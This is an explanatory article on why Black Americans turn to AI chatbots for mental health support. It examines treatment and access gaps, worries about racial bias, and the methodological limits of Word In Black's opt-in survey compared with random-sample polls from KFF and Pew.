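# Black Americans' use of AI for mental health support

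## Mental health care for Black Americans and what AI chatbots offer

Black Americans turn to AI for mental health support because care is hard to get, but they fear racial bias in the technology, according to *WIB Report* (Gore, 2026). Gore wrote the piece for Word In Black, a collaborative of Black news publishers, and the Washington Informer published it on 3 December 2026.

AI here mostly means chatbots, which are programs that answer typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. They run on large language models, software trained on huge quantities of text to produce more text. Care means treatment by a psychiatrist, psychologist, counsellor, social worker or other licensed professional. Americans pay for it through private insurance, through public programmes such as Medicaid (for people on low incomes) or out of pocket. Among adults with a mental illness, Black adults get treatment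 much less often than White adults, and neither income nor insurance comes close to explaining the gap.

### The access gap

An access gap is a difference between groups in their ability to get the care they need, whether the obstacle is cost, insurance, a shortage of clinicians or the lack of a clinician they trust. The official measure of who gets treatment is the National Survey on Drug Use and Health (NSDUH), which the federal Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA) runs every year. In the latest survey, 40.5% of Black adults with a mental illness had received treatment in the past year, compared with 50.9% of all US adults with one. These figures come from Black Health's *Mental Health Treatment for Black Adults*, a data page that transcribes SAMHSA's *2025 NSDUH Detailed Tables* (2026).

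That comparison makes the gap look smaller than it is, because "all US adults" includes Black adults, along with Hispanic and Asian adults, whose treatment rates are also low. The best source for a direct comparison between Black and White adults is the previous year's survey. SAMHSA's *Mental Health Treatment among People Who Had a Mental Health Condition* (2025) put the 2024 rates at 38.5% for Black adults and 57.9% for White adults. The increase from 38.5% to 40.5% is not reliable evidence of progress, because the agency reworded its questions on inpatient and outpatient treatment in June 2024. SAMHSA's *2025 National Survey on Drug Use and Health (NSDUH) Releases* warns against comparing the 2025 treatment figures with earlier ones.

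The survey's definition of treatment is also broad, including prescriptions, telehealth appointments and counselling in jail. About six in ten Black adults with a mental illness had none of these in the past year.

Differences in income and schooling appear to explain little of the treatment gap between Black and White adults. SAMHSA found that 38.5% of Black adults received treatment, compared with 57.9% of White adults. Black adults were therefore about 0.66 times as likely to be treated, which corresponds to an odds ratio of roughly 0.45. The odds ratio is further from 1 because treatment is common. After SAMHSA adjusted for age, sex, education, region, type of county and poverty level, the odds ratio was 0.47 (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.58). The adjustment left out insurance and trust in clinicians, so either could still be part of the explanation.

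Younger people show the same pattern. Among adolescents who had a major depressive episode in 2024, 44.7% of Black and 67.7% of White adolescents received treatment. *Racial gaps persist in mental healthcare for young adults with suicidal thoughts*, in Becker's Behavioral Health, describes a June 2026 JAMA Pediatrics paper on 27,400 respondents to the same national survey, aged 18 to 25. Fewer than half of those with suicidal thoughts or behaviour had received any mental health care, and young adults from racial and ethnic minorities were far less likely to have received it than their White peers.

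Lower need does not explain the difference, since all these rates cover only people with a condition. Black adults have a lower measured rate of mental illness (17.2%, against 20.6% nationally, in Black Health's transcription). But *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mental Health Care* (2024), from the health policy organisation KFF, notes that clinicians may underdiagnose mental illness among people of colour, in part because screening tools lack cultural sensitivity.

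In KFF's own 2023 survey of more than 6,000 adults, 39% of Black adults who rated their mental health as fair or poor had received services in the past three years, compared with 50% of White adults. But Black adults in this group were no more likely to say they had gone without care they thought they needed (47%, compared with 53% of White adults). So some of the people in the access gap had not tried and failed to find a therapist. They may not think of their distress as something a clinician treats, or may not expect much from the clinicians available.

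Differences in insurance coverage, a familiar explanation for gaps in American health care, seem to explain little of the gap in mental health treatment between Black and White adults. According to CDC's *U.S. Uninsured Rate Unchanged in 2025* (2026), 11.3% of Black adults aged 18 to 64 had no health insurance in 2025, compared with 8.5% of White adults. The rate for Black adults was 14.1% in 2021. Coverage does matter to people who lack it. In KFF's survey, 48% of insured adults in fair or poor mental health had received services, compared with 27% of those without insurance. But multiplying that 21-point difference by the 2.8-point difference in coverage gives a treatment gap of only about 0.6 points, and the actual gap is about 19 points. This is a rough estimate that mixes two surveys, but it would have to be far too low for insurance to be the main cause.

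Health insurance coverage may fall. WDEF's *About 8% of the country lacked health insurance in 2025* cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that changes to Medicaid could leave 10 million more people uninsured over a decade. The expiry of some insurance subsidies is also likely to reduce enrolment in 2026.

Even people with insurance may struggle to afford treatment. Of the adults in KFF's survey who had received or looked for mental health care for themselves or their children, 41% said it was difficult to find a provider they could afford, and 36% had trouble finding one who would take their insurance. Among adults who needed care but never looked for it, the most common reason was expected cost, at 37%. These figures show that cost deters people, but they combine adults of all races, so they don't show whether it deters Black adults more.

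### Barriers that insurance does not remove

Even insured patients have to find a provider with an open appointment. Among people who had sought or received care, 44% told KFF that timely treatment was hard to find. Nearly a third of those who never looked for care said they were too busy or could not take time off. Americans of every background complain about waiting and scheduling, as they do about cost.

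The racial difference is clearer when people describe the kind of provider they want. Culturally responsive care takes account of a patient's culture and experiences, including racism. In KFF's survey, 46% of Black adults who had sought or received care found it difficult to get a provider who could understand their background and experiences, compared with 38% of White adults. Among those who needed care but did not seek it, 21% of Black adults and 10% of White adults said a main reason was that they did not expect to find a provider who shared their background.

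That expectation is realistic. In 2016, the most recent year in the American Psychological Association's workforce data, only 4% of active US psychologists were Black, compared with 12% of the population, Black Health reports. The figure is a decade old, but the profession changes slowly because training takes many years. Patients can get culturally responsive care from a clinician of another race, but many see a shared background as the best available sign that they will not have to explain themselves first.

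*I think we're on a cusp of some change* (McCall, Foster and colleagues, 2025) illustrates what such explaining involves. The researchers held four focus groups, at a county library in Durham and at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, with 20 women who identified as Black or multiracial. One participant, aged 23, described Black women as "hypervisible but also overlooked". Another recalled teachers who repeatedly called her aggressive in an evaluation. Participants said that representation among mental health providers mattered, and several said they were expected to be the strong one at home, who does not cry. Nineteen of the 20 held at least a bachelor's degree, so the groups are a poor guide to how common these views are, but they help explain why a patient might care about a therapist's race.

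Stigma and past mistreatment are also barriers to care. Adults who said a health care provider had treated them unfairly or with disrespect were more than twice as likely as others to have gone without mental health care they thought they needed (41% against 18%), and KFF notes that Black adults report such treatment more often than White adults. The association does not prove that bad experiences cause people to go without care, because people in worse health see more doctors and so have more chances to be treated badly. Still, the difference remained among adults in fair or poor mental health (67% against 40%).

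American clinicians diagnose schizophrenia more often in Black patients than in White patients, a pattern researchers have documented for decades. *The weaponization of medicine*, an article on early psychosis in the Black community, discusses a meta-analysis of US studies by Olbert and colleagues, which found that Black people were about 2.4 times as likely as White people to receive the diagnosis. The meta-analysis found no significant reduction in this disparity when clinicians used structured interviews, which follow a fixed list of questions, though it could have missed a small one.

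Records of office visits show a similar pattern. *Examining racial disparity in psychotic disorders related ambulatory care visits* covers 1,155 visits between 2010 and 2015 by patients with schizophrenia or a related diagnosis. Black patients made 24% of the visits for schizophrenia and 26% of those for unspecified psychosis, about twice their share of the population.

Hardship and discrimination could raise the true rate of illness, so a higher rate of diagnosis does not by itself prove error. However, *Racial differences in the major clinical symptom domains of bipolar disorder* raises the possibility that clinicians apply different diagnostic thresholds to Black patients, which is a plausible source of error. Clinicians may miss bipolar disorder, an illness of extreme highs and lows in mood, and attribute its symptoms to schizophrenia or major depression. Bipolar disorder calls for different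 long-term treatment from either, so a misdiagnosed patient may take the wrong drugs for years.

A model is racially biased if its output differs systematically with a person's race, or signs of it, when the relevant facts are the same. Language models could reproduce this history of bias because they learn from text that people wrote, including clinical text. But the care that a chatbot might supplement or replace has the same problem, so a fair test would compare the model with human clinicians as they actually practise.

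### What Black parents and young adults report

The most detailed recent survey of these barriers among Black families comes from the Child Mind Institute, a non-profit that treats children with mental health and learning disorders, and the Steve Fund, which works on the mental health of young people of colour. Ipsos polled 1,000 Black parents of children under 18 and 500 Black adults aged 18 to 24 between 30 July and 22 August 2024. According to the Steve Fund, all the parents had at some time been concerned about their child's emotional or behavioural well-being, and all the young adults about their own. The percentages therefore describe people who have had reason to think about care, not Black families in general.

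HealthWell Foundation's *Black Families Face Barriers Accessing Mental Health Care* (2025) reports that 87% of the parents and 72% of the young adults surveyed agreed that professional treatment would be beneficial, and that 77% of parents and 59% of young adults were satisfied with treatment they or their child had received. Both groups reported an average of about three mental health challenges, and professionals had treated fewer than two of them. Black Enterprise's *New Study Raises Awareness On Barriers Black Families Face* adds that 69% of young adults reported anxiety and 62% reported depression, while 46% of parents reported anxiety in their children and 28% reported depression. The common obstacles to treatment were high costs, limited insurance coverage, long waiting lists and a shortage of local providers.

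Among parents, 35% said they had experienced racial discrimination in the mental health system, as did 28% of young adults. About half of each group agreed that White professionals do not understand how racism has affected their own or their child's mental health. But 48% of parents and 40% of young adults said the same of professionals of colour who are not Black, so matching patients with any clinician of colour might not solve this. About half of all respondents also worried that providers prescribe medication too quickly, according to the Child Mind Institute.

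The young adults are in the weakest position. Stereotypes about mental illness kept 42% of them from seeking treatment, compared with 28% of parents. Safiya Addison, a vice president at the institute, told the HealthWell Foundation that children's clinics help families navigate the system, but an 18-year-old who has left school and the paediatrician must do so on their own. Young men were more likely than young women to prefer family or friends for help with mental health (44% compared with 31%).

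Ipsos' questionnaire *Mental Health Support for Black Families* (2025) asked respondents whom or what they turn to when they are worried about mental health. The options included a place of worship, a Google search, social media and telehealth, but not an AI chatbot, although ChatGPT had by then been public for more than a year and a half. The survey therefore documents conditions that might lead people to use a chatbot, but it cannot show whether anyone did.

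### Random samples and open invitations

How well a survey like this represents people who did not take part depends on how the pollster recruited participants. In a probability sample, researchers draw people at random from a known population, which lets them estimate the sampling error. An opt-in survey is open to anyone who accepts an open invitation, so its results may not match the wider population.

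In a hypothetical town of 10,000 adults, 1,000 (10%) have used a chatbot for emotional support. A researcher who draws 500 names at random and gets an answer from everyone should find about 50 users. In 19 out of 20 such draws, the result will fall between roughly 7% and 13%. A local newspaper instead posts a link to a survey on AI and mental health. The subject interests chatbot users, so 6% of them respond, compared with 2% of everyone else. The newspaper hears from 60 users and 180 non-users and concludes that 25% of the town has used chatbots this way. If more publicity doubled both response rates, the result would still be 25%.

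Pollsters can reduce such distortion by weighting, which means counting some answers more heavily so that the sample matches the population on traits like age and income. But weighting cannot correct for a trait nobody measured, such as interest in chatbots.

SAMHSA's national survey uses a probability sample. The St. Louis American carried an open invitation from Word In Black for Black adults to take a survey of about five minutes on AI and mental health, so that sample is opt-in. Ipsos' *Mental Health Support for Black Families Study* (2025), which surveyed Black parents and young adults, is harder to classify because it describes its sample as nationally representative and weighted by gender, age, region and household income, but does not state how the company recruited respondents. Readers can be more confident in the study's large differences, such as the one between parents and young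 adults on stigma, than in any single percentage.

### What a chatbot offers, and what it leaves out

Someone facing these obstacles can open a general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, within a minute. Developers made these chatbots for any task and did not design them as mental health treatments. The large companies offer free versions, and users don't have to join a waiting list, take time off work, or speak to a receptionist who might know their family. The 46% of Black parents and young adults who told Ipsos that a mental health label would do harm may also care that talking to a chatbot puts no diagnosis on a medical record. BlackDoctor.pro's *Patients Are Turning to AI for Mental Health Support* mentions research in which people expected less stigma when they shared their struggles with an AI chatbot.

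Some Black practitioners see promise in AI. Nijima Smalls, an emotional wellness coach, told McQueen of the AFRO newspaper that it can help remove some of the barriers to mental health services. The women who spoke to McCall and colleagues were also willing to try digital tools, but those conversations took place in January 2020, almost three years before ChatGPT appeared, and the example was a smartphone app.

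A chatbot keeps a conversation private from relatives, employers and fellow churchgoers, provided that nobody else opens the account. It does not keep it private from the company that runs the chatbot, which may store what the user typed and ordinarily does not owe the duty of confidentiality that binds a therapist. Easy access also does not settle the complaint about understanding. A chatbot can write fluently about racism, but only testing can show whether it gives a Black user advice as good as it gives a White user with the same problem.

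A purpose-built mental health chatbot is designed and tested to deliver psychological support. Its makers typically build it around an established method, such as cognitive behavioural therapy, in which people practise noticing and changing unhelpful patterns of thought and behaviour. They also decide in advance what it should do if a user mentions suicide. The underlying language model may be much the same as in a general-purpose chatbot, but the design around it and the evidence that it works are different. In a June article by Gore (2026), Grewal, an executive at Therapy Companion, argued that the people whom the mental health system serves worst are also the most exposed to AI "that isn't built to help them". The distinction is real, although his company has a commercial interest in it.

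Unlike either kind of chatbot, clinicians examine patients and make diagnoses for which they are accountable, and some can prescribe. They can also arrange emergency care, and a licensing board can discipline them for negligence. California legislators have tried to write this boundary into law. State Senator Steve Padilla meant his bill to let AI handle administrative work and support clinicians, but not practise psychotherapy (Ibarra, 2026, *As AI ‘Therapists’ Dish Out Advice*).

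Drexel University researchers analysed millions of Reddit posts, and *Drexel Study Reveals How People Use AI for Mental Health Support* reports that most users regarded AI tools as a supplement to human therapy. They valued the reassurance and practical guidance but worried about misinformation and about becoming dependent. Reddit users choose to post, so this is also opt-in evidence. However, a survey described by Syracuse University's Maxwell School found that 28% of participants who had previously seen a counsellor relied less on human professionals after they began talking to AI about their mental health. Most Black adults with a mental illness received no treatment in the past year, and for them a chatbot may be the only thing resembling care rather than a supplement to it.

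People can also get free help at night by calling 988, which has let anyone in the United States reach a crisis counsellor since July 2022. A year later, though, only 16% of Black adults and 21% of White adults told KFF they had heard a lot or some about it. In the Maxwell School survey, young adults were far more likely to name AI than 988 as a possible source of support.

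## The Word In Black research published in December 2026

Word In Black's Insights and Research Division surveyed 764 Black adults about AI and mental health between 31 July and 4 September 2026. BlackPressUSA's *Black Community Perspectives on AI in Mental Health*, a newswire item from the Atlanta Daily World dated 3 December, gives Word In Black's own account of the results. Gore's article in the Washington Informer almost certainly covers the same research, because it was published the same day with "WIB Report" (WIB is short for Word In Black) in its headline.

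Christa Mahlobo, a research scientist at Word In Black, probably led the survey. The Washington Informer tagged Gore's article with her name, and she wrote the division's earlier report on food and health. According to her Word In Black profile, she has a doctorate from Pennsylvania State University, where she studied how Black Americans' racial identity and upbringing in adolescence relate to their flourishing in early adulthood. That training suits a survey about identity, discrimination and trust. It was not clinical, but that would matter only if readers took respondents' opinions of chatbots as evidence that chatbots relieve depression or anxiety.

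The Washington Informer's other tags include KFF and the journal *npj Digital Medicine*. These presumably refer to KFF's national poll of adults from March 2026 and an experiment on whether AI models treat psychiatric patients differently by race. Readers could easily mistake either for Word In Black's own findings, because Gore's June article on AI and health for the collaborative took its figures on chatbot use from other organisations, mainly KFF and the research institute RAND.

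### What respondents told Word In Black

About 80% of respondents believe that AI will change the world. Nearly 70% use ChatGPT, and almost 60% think they will use AI in everyday life. If the last two figures are about right, roughly a tenth or more of respondents use ChatGPT without expecting to use AI in everyday life, so some ChatGPT users must use it only occasionally.

None of these percentages measures use for mental health. BlackPressUSA's summary lists "managing mental health concerns" among the things these ChatGPT users do with it, but the 70% also includes people who use it only for other tasks, such as writing cover letters. Word In Black wrote that "many" Black Americans use chatbots to deal with stress, anxiety, grief and the weight of discrimination. Readers can't work out from the three percentages above how many respondents did so, what reasons they gave or how many fear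 racial bias.

The division asked respondents how they use AI, how well they feel they understand it, whether they had used it for mental health support and, if so, why. It also asked whether they found AI trustworthy, accurate, kind and culturally appropriate, and whether they believe companies build, train and deploy it with Black communities in mind.

Some of these questions are about the respondent's own experience and others are about the industry, so the answers may differ. A woman who talks to ChatGPT after a bad day at work may find it kind and still believe that its makers gave no thought to people like her. Her answers are also better evidence of whether the chatbot seemed kind than of whether its advice was accurate or racially biased.

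Word In Black and its reporter describe the respondents' doubts differently. The summary line of Gore's article is that Black Americans "fear racial bias in the tech". Word In Black wrote that what it found "is not fear of the technology" and called the attitude "specific, widely shared, and carefully reasoned". The two descriptions are compatible if respondents worry about bias but not about AI in general, which fits their heavy use of ChatGPT.

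### Who answered

Word In Black recruited at least some of its respondents through an open invitation in the St. Louis American, with a link that read "AI and mental health survey". It promised readers confidentiality and told them that AI is "already part of daily life for a lot of us", including, increasingly, people looking for support "when things get hard". It then asked whether they trusted an AI chatbot in a crisis and whether they thought the people building these tools understood their experience.

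Anyone who clicked on it therefore knew the subject and had just read that other people use AI this way. This may have made some respondents more willing to admit something they had kept private, and led others to count a passing exchange with ChatGPT as support. Low trust on the crisis question would not contradict high use, because a person can sensibly use a chatbot for everyday stress without trusting it with suicidal thoughts.

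The division's food survey is the best guide to how the division works. *At the Table* (Mahlobo, 2026) reports answers from 1,249 Black Americans who read Word In Black or one of 10 partner publications. Mahlobo weighted the results to match Black adults in the United States by age and region, but not by education or income. Before weighting, 557 respondents (45%) were 55 or older, 397 (32%) had a postgraduate or professional degree, and 373 (30%) lived in households with an income of at least $100,000. Only 419 (34%) lived in the South, although more than half of Black Americans do.

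Weighting can correct the shortage of Southerners and the surplus of older people, but it leaves most of the surplus of highly educated people. That surplus probably matters more in a survey about AI than in one about groceries, because many graduates use chatbots at work. The division may have recruited and weighted differently for the AI survey, but an open invitation in a Black newspaper suggests a similar pool of respondents. Such an invitation would also miss many people who don't read Black newspapers.

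Mahlobo subtitled the food study a "reader survey", but the news pages presented its findings as the views of Black Americans in general, as in Gore's (2026) headline, *Black Americans Have Doubts About the U.S. Food System*. The December summary about Black Americans turning to AI generalizes in the same way if the respondents were also mostly readers.

The division's earlier study of racial healing covered some of the same topics, including trust in institutions, discrimination and mental health. Word In Black said it drew on "original national survey data". "National" can mean only that respondents lived in many parts of the country, as the food survey's readers did, and does not imply that the division chose them at random.

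### How the title can raise both use and worry

A survey invitation titled "AI and mental health" attracts people who have used a chatbot for support, but also people who worry about AI, including those who have never used it this way. In a hypothetical example, 15% of a publisher's 10,000 Black readers have used a chatbot for mental health support, 25% have not but worry about AI, and 60% have not and rarely think about the subject. With that title, 6% of the users, 4% of the worried non-users and 1% of everyone else reply. If the same questionnaire were titled "Daily life in 2026", 2% of each group would reply.

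| Hypothetical group | All readers | Replies to "AI and mental health" | Replies to "Daily life in 2026" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have used a chatbot for support | 1,500 (15%) | 90 (36%) | 30 (15%) |
| Have not, but worry about AI | 2,500 (25%) | 100 (40%) | 50 (25%) |
| Have not, and rarely think about it | 6,000 (60%) | 60 (24%) | 120 (60%) |
| Total | 10,000 | 250 | 200 |

Under the first title, the measured rate of use is more than double the true rate, and measured worry among non-users is also too high, because people with no strong connection to the subject are underrepresented. The publisher would conclude that its readers are both heavy users and heavy worriers, much like the pattern in Gore's summary. An open survey could therefore produce such a pattern even when most readers are indifferent. The response rates here are invented, so this doesn't show that the real pattern is false.

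Self-selection could also lower the measured rate. People in serious distress may not feel like filling in a questionnaire, and some who use a chatbot because it is private may not want to tell a newspaper about it, even confidentially.

Recent coverage may also have affected the answers. In June, about six weeks or more before the survey opened, Word In Black told its readers that "chatbots often echo racial biases" and advertised a live debate called "Is AI Hurting Black America?" Respondents who had followed that coverage may be better informed, but their stated worries about bias are partly a result of the reporting and not independent support for it.

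### Checking the sample against national polls

A random-sample poll offers a partial check on whether Word In Black's respondents use AI more than other Black adults. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults between 17 and 23 February, from a panel it recruits by randomly sampling addresses. NextShark's *Asian Americans more optimistic than pessimistic about AI, survey finds* reports that 49% of Black adults in the poll used AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, compared with 49% of Hispanic adults, 46% of White adults and 70% of Asian adults.

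Word In Black's figure of nearly 70% is about 20 points higher than Pew's, even though it covers only ChatGPT and Pew's covers any chatbot. Chatbot use has probably grown since February, but it would have had to grow very fast to explain the whole gap. If Word In Black had drawn its 764 respondents at random, the margin of error would be about 3 points either way, which is also too small to explain it. The gap more likely exists because the sample leans towards people who already use AI.

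That would also inflate any figure for mental health use, because only people who use AI can use it for support. Suppose 30% of the respondents had done so. If the chatbot users in the sample resembled Black chatbot users nationally, adjusting to Pew's level of chatbot use would reduce the 30% to about 21% (30 × 49 ÷ 70). Growth in chatbot use since February would make the correction smaller. The survey's title would make it larger, because it attracts chatbot users who have talked to a chatbot about their feelings more than those who haven't.

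The wording of the question can matter even more. In August 2025, YouGov found that only 4% of 1,502 American adults had ever used AI-powered tools for mental health or emotional well-being. Verasight's *Roughly three-quarters have never turned to AI for mental-health support* reports that 22% of 1,519 adults surveyed in early September had ever used AI for mental health or emotional support. About half of those users had done so in the previous 30 days. Use cannot have risen fivefold in a month. YouGov's respondents may have taken "AI-powered tools for mental health" to mean a special app, while someone who had confided in ChatGPT could more easily say yes to Verasight. The two companies also recruit people differently.

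A survey of 507 adults, conducted from 5 to 8 December 2025, produced a still higher figure. George Mason University's *New survey explores the promise and peril of using AI* (2025) describes the survey as nationally representative. OPEN MINDS's *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress* reports that 53.6% said they use chatbots to help manage stress, anxiety or other mental health needs, rising to 80% among people aged 25 to 34. The wording could include asking for tips on getting to sleep. But 53.6% is hard to believe as a share of all adults, because Pew's figures by race imply that only about half of adults were using chatbots for any purpose two months later. Either the sample leaned heavily towards AI users or the percentage excluded people who don't use chatbots.

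Word In Black's list of stress, anxiety, grief and discrimination is closer to George Mason's broad wording than to YouGov's. Its respondents may therefore be counting things that YouGov's respondents would not have, and comparing the Word In Black and YouGov results would provide little evidence about race.

### What the survey can still show

General polls usually include few Black respondents. A poll of 507 adults that matched the US population would include only about 61 Black people, and even with perfect random sampling, a percentage based on 61 people could be off by 12 or 13 points either way. With 764 Black respondents, Word In Black can compare older people with younger ones, or men with women, in much more detail. These comparisons are more reliable than the overall percentages as long as the invitation attracted both groups in much the same way. Mahlobo compared age groups in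 the food survey, where 41% of respondents aged 18 to 34 ate food prepared outside the home at least three times a week, compared with 22.5% of those aged 55 and over.

The division can also ask about things general polls tend to leave out, such as whether a chatbot seemed kind or understood an experience of racism. Some respondents may speak more frankly about these subjects to a Black-run news organisation than to a polling company.

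Open questions are especially useful for learning what people mean. When Mahlobo asked readers how rising prices had changed their shopping, one replied, "Put it back or find a cheaper unhealthy version". She grouped such replies under headings like trading down, stretching meals and cutting back. Open answers about AI could separate worries that a percentage for "fear of bias" would combine. One respondent might expect a chatbot to misread African American English, the variety of English that many Black Americans speak, while another might fear that it would treat anger about racism as a symptom. Developers would need to address these problems differently, and a few clear accounts would be enough to show that both deserve testing.

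The survey is weaker evidence on which reasons are most common. If people who could not afford a therapist were more willing to take part than people who were just curious about ChatGPT, cost would look like a more important reason than it is. Comparisons with outside surveys also need care. Mahlobo's readers put price first when choosing a food shop, while in a national survey taste drove food and drink purchases. She suggested that economic inequality probably explained the difference, but people can choose a shop for its prices and still choose food there for its taste.

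Gore's summary says that Black Americans turn to AI *due to* gaps in access, which is a stronger claim than a list of reasons. Respondents' explanations of why they think they used a chatbot are useful, but many people who can easily get care also use chatbots, and many who cannot get care don't. To find out whether poor access increases use, researchers have to compare people with good and poor access to care, preferably in a random sample.

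## KFF's national poll of adults, March 2026

Between 24 February and 2 March 2026, KFF asked a random sample of American adults whether they had used AI for information or advice about their mental health in the past year. KFF (2026) found that 21% of Black adults had done so, compared with 19% of Hispanic adults, 12% of White adults and 16% of adults overall. Use was also higher among uninsured adults (30%, compared with 14% of insured adults) and adults under 30 (28%). KFF's poll allows comparisons between Black and White adults and between insured and uninsured adults, which Word In Black's survey does not.

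KFF surveyed 1,343 adults in English or Spanish, online or by telephone. Of these, 1,019 belonged to the SSRS Opinion Panel, which recruits its members through randomly chosen addresses and phone numbers. KFF reached the other 324 by dialling a random sample of prepaid mobile numbers, drawn to reach more Black and Hispanic people. It then weighted the results by age, education, race and several other traits, including how often people use the internet. Adjusting for internet use is useful in a poll about AI because heavy internet users are easier to recruit online and probably more likely to use chatbots.

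Much of the AI use KFF counted does not resemble therapy. Among all adults, 11% had used AI to look up symptoms or general information about a mental health condition, 11% to get advice or coping skills, 10% to compare treatments and 7% to help decide whether to seek professional care. Only 9%, a little over half of the 16%, had talked through personal concerns with it, as they might with a companion.

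### How large the racial gap is

KFF did not publish the number of Black respondents in March or a margin of error for them. In a similar poll in May, KFF (2026) interviewed 2,480 adults, of whom 435 were Black and 1,355 were White. The same proportions in March would mean about 235 Black and 735 White respondents. Judging from the margins KFF published for other groups, weighting makes the margins of error about a quarter wider than sample size alone would.

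On these assumptions, the figure is 21% for Black adults, give or take 6.6 points, and 12% for White adults, give or take 3. The margin for the 9-point gap is the square root of 6.6² + 3², or about 7 points, so the true gap could be from 2 to 16 points. If KFF interviewed only 160 Black adults, which would match their share of the population, that margin would be about 8.5 points, just under the 9-point gap.

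A second random sample also shows a gap between Black and White adults, which makes chance a less likely explanation. In the February survey by Pew Research Center (2026), one in ten adults said they use chatbots for emotional support. Pew's *Racial and ethnic differences in how adults use and view AI* (2026) puts the share at 15% of Black adults and 7% of White adults.

Overall chatbot use explains little of this difference, because Black and White adults in Pew's survey were about equally likely to use chatbots. The figures imply that about 31% of Black chatbot users used them for emotional support, compared with 15% of White users. KFF also found no racial difference in the use of AI for physical health.

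However, Pew found another eight-point gap, with 18% of Black adults and 10% of White adults getting news from chatbots. A shortage of therapists cannot explain that gap, so some of the difference in use for emotional support may come from a broader difference in what people do with chatbots, rather than from anything specific to mental health care.

### Reasons, follow-up and trust

KFF asked everyone who had used AI for physical or mental health why they did so. The most common major reason was wanting quick or immediate information or support (65%), followed by wanting to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider (41%) and feeling more comfortable looking up health topics privately (36%). Being unable to afford a provider was a major reason for 19%, and having no regular provider or being unable to get an appointment was a major reason for 18%.

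Some groups were much more likely to cite these last two reasons. Among users under 30, 38% cited lack of a provider or appointment, compared with 6% of those aged 50 and over. Among users with household incomes below $40,000, 32% cited cost. KFF did not publish the reasons by race, and they are not specific to mental health. Of the 458 people who answered, 234 had asked AI about mental health, so about half had used it only for physical health.

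KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) reports that 58% of those who used AI for mental health did not later follow up with a mental health professional. The margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, based on 234 users.

Among people who had used AI for mental health, adults under 30 were about as likely as users of all ages to have seen a professional afterwards. Twenty-eight per cent of adults under 30 had used AI this way, and 16% had done so without seeing a professional afterwards, which is 57% of the users in that age group. The 16% figure is more than twice the share among adults aged 50 and over, but it is a share of all adults under 30, including those who never used AI for mental health. People who didn't follow up also didn't necessarily miss care they needed. Someone who asked for tips on calming down before an exam, for example,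 may have had no reason to see a therapist.

Among people who had used AI for mental health, 62% trusted it at least a fair amount to provide reliable mental health information, compared with 16% of those who had not. People who trust AI are more likely to try a chatbot, and a good experience may increase trust, so a single poll can't show which came first. Most users (85%) were satisfied with the quality of the answers, but only 27% were very satisfied.

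*Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (Becker's Behavioral Health) reports a June 2026 Pew survey in which 36% of adults thought chatbots do more to hurt than help people who use them for depression, while 17% thought they do more to help.

### Does poor access explain the gap?

Insurance coverage would explain little of the nine-point gap between Black and White adults in using AI for mental health. EMARKETER's *Black and Hispanic consumers are more likely to use AI* cites KFF figures for 2023, when 10% of Black adults and 7% of White adults were uninsured. The official figures for 2025 show a similar difference. Uninsured people were 16 points more likely to use AI for mental health, so a three-point difference in coverage would produce a difference in use of about half a point (0.03 × 16 = 0.48).

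The 16-point figure is uncertain because KFF interviewed only about 180 uninsured people in March. But even if the true figure were 25 points, insurance would account for less than one point of the racial gap. Insurance accounts for somewhat more of the seven-point gap between Hispanic and White adults, about 1.8 points, as 18% of Hispanic adults were uninsured in 2023.

Age probably explains more of the racial difference than insurance does. Black adults are younger on average than White adults, and younger adults use AI more. KFF published the age mix of its whole sample but not of each racial group, so each group's age shares in this table are assumptions.

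| Age | Used AI for mental health (KFF) | Assumed share of Black adults | Assumed share of White adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 28% | 23% | 17% |
| 30–49 | 18% | 36% | 30% |
| 50 and over | 8% | 41% | 53% |
| Use expected from age alone | | 16.2% | 14.4% |

On these assumptions, age accounts for 1.8 of the nine points. If the two groups differed twice as much in age, age would still account for less than four. Young adults are more often uninsured, so the effects of age and insurance overlap. Together they explain at most about 2.3 points, leaving nearly seven unexplained. Age may matter less in future, since NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* found that use of AI for health information grew most among first-time users and adults aged 45 and over.

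This calculation leaves out the barriers that insurance does not remove, mainly cost and the lack of a suitable clinician. Cost is a bigger problem for Black adults. EMARKETER cites a January KFF survey in which 55% of them found health care hard to afford, compared with 44% of the whole population. But for that 11-point difference to account for the remaining seven points, people who struggle with costs would have to be more than 60 percentage points more likely to use AI than people who don't. White adults probably struggle a little less than the population as a whole, which would reduce the required effect, but it would still be implausibly large.

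Difficulty finding a clinician who understands one's background has the same limitation. In KFF's 2023 survey, Black adults who had sought or received care reported it only eight percentage points more often than White adults. Simple multiplication doesn't account for the possibility that several barriers could add up, or that each could push Black adults towards AI more strongly than it pushes White adults, for example if past discrimination makes a long search for a therapist seem pointless.

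Rates of untreated mental illness are also a problem for the access explanation. Multiplying the rate of mental illness in SAMHSA's 2025 survey by the share of people with an illness who went untreated gives 10.2% of all Black adults and 10.1% of all US adults. The results are similar because Black adults' lower measured rate of illness offsets their lower rate of treatment. If AI users were mostly people with an untreated illness, use should differ little by race.

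The calculation is less damaging if surveys miss illness in Black adults, as KFF suggests clinicians may. Many people also use chatbots for stress or grief that would not count as an illness in any survey, and for them access might mean having someone to talk to.

A proper test would compare Black and White adults who are alike in age, insurance, ability to pay and ability to find a clinician. KFF notes that race, age and insurance are interrelated, but it reported each comparison separately. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2026) came closest to such a test. It reports the survey that Syracuse University's Maxwell School described, which covered 1,805 adults aged 18 to 49 from a commercial online panel in October 2025. The invitation mentioned mental health but not AI, so it was less likely than Word In Black's invitation to attract people with strong views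 about chatbots.

Ueda and colleagues adjusted for age, gender, income, education, employment, having a partner, having friends to confide in, symptoms of depression and anxiety, suicidal thoughts and past counselling. Black respondents still had about twice the odds of White respondents of using AI for mental health in a typical week (odds ratio 2.09, 95% confidence interval 1.55 to 2.82). If 30% of a group of White respondents used it, that ratio would mean about 47% of similar Black respondents did. The odds ratio for heavy use, such as daily use, was 2.77, though only 99 people in the sample were heavy users.

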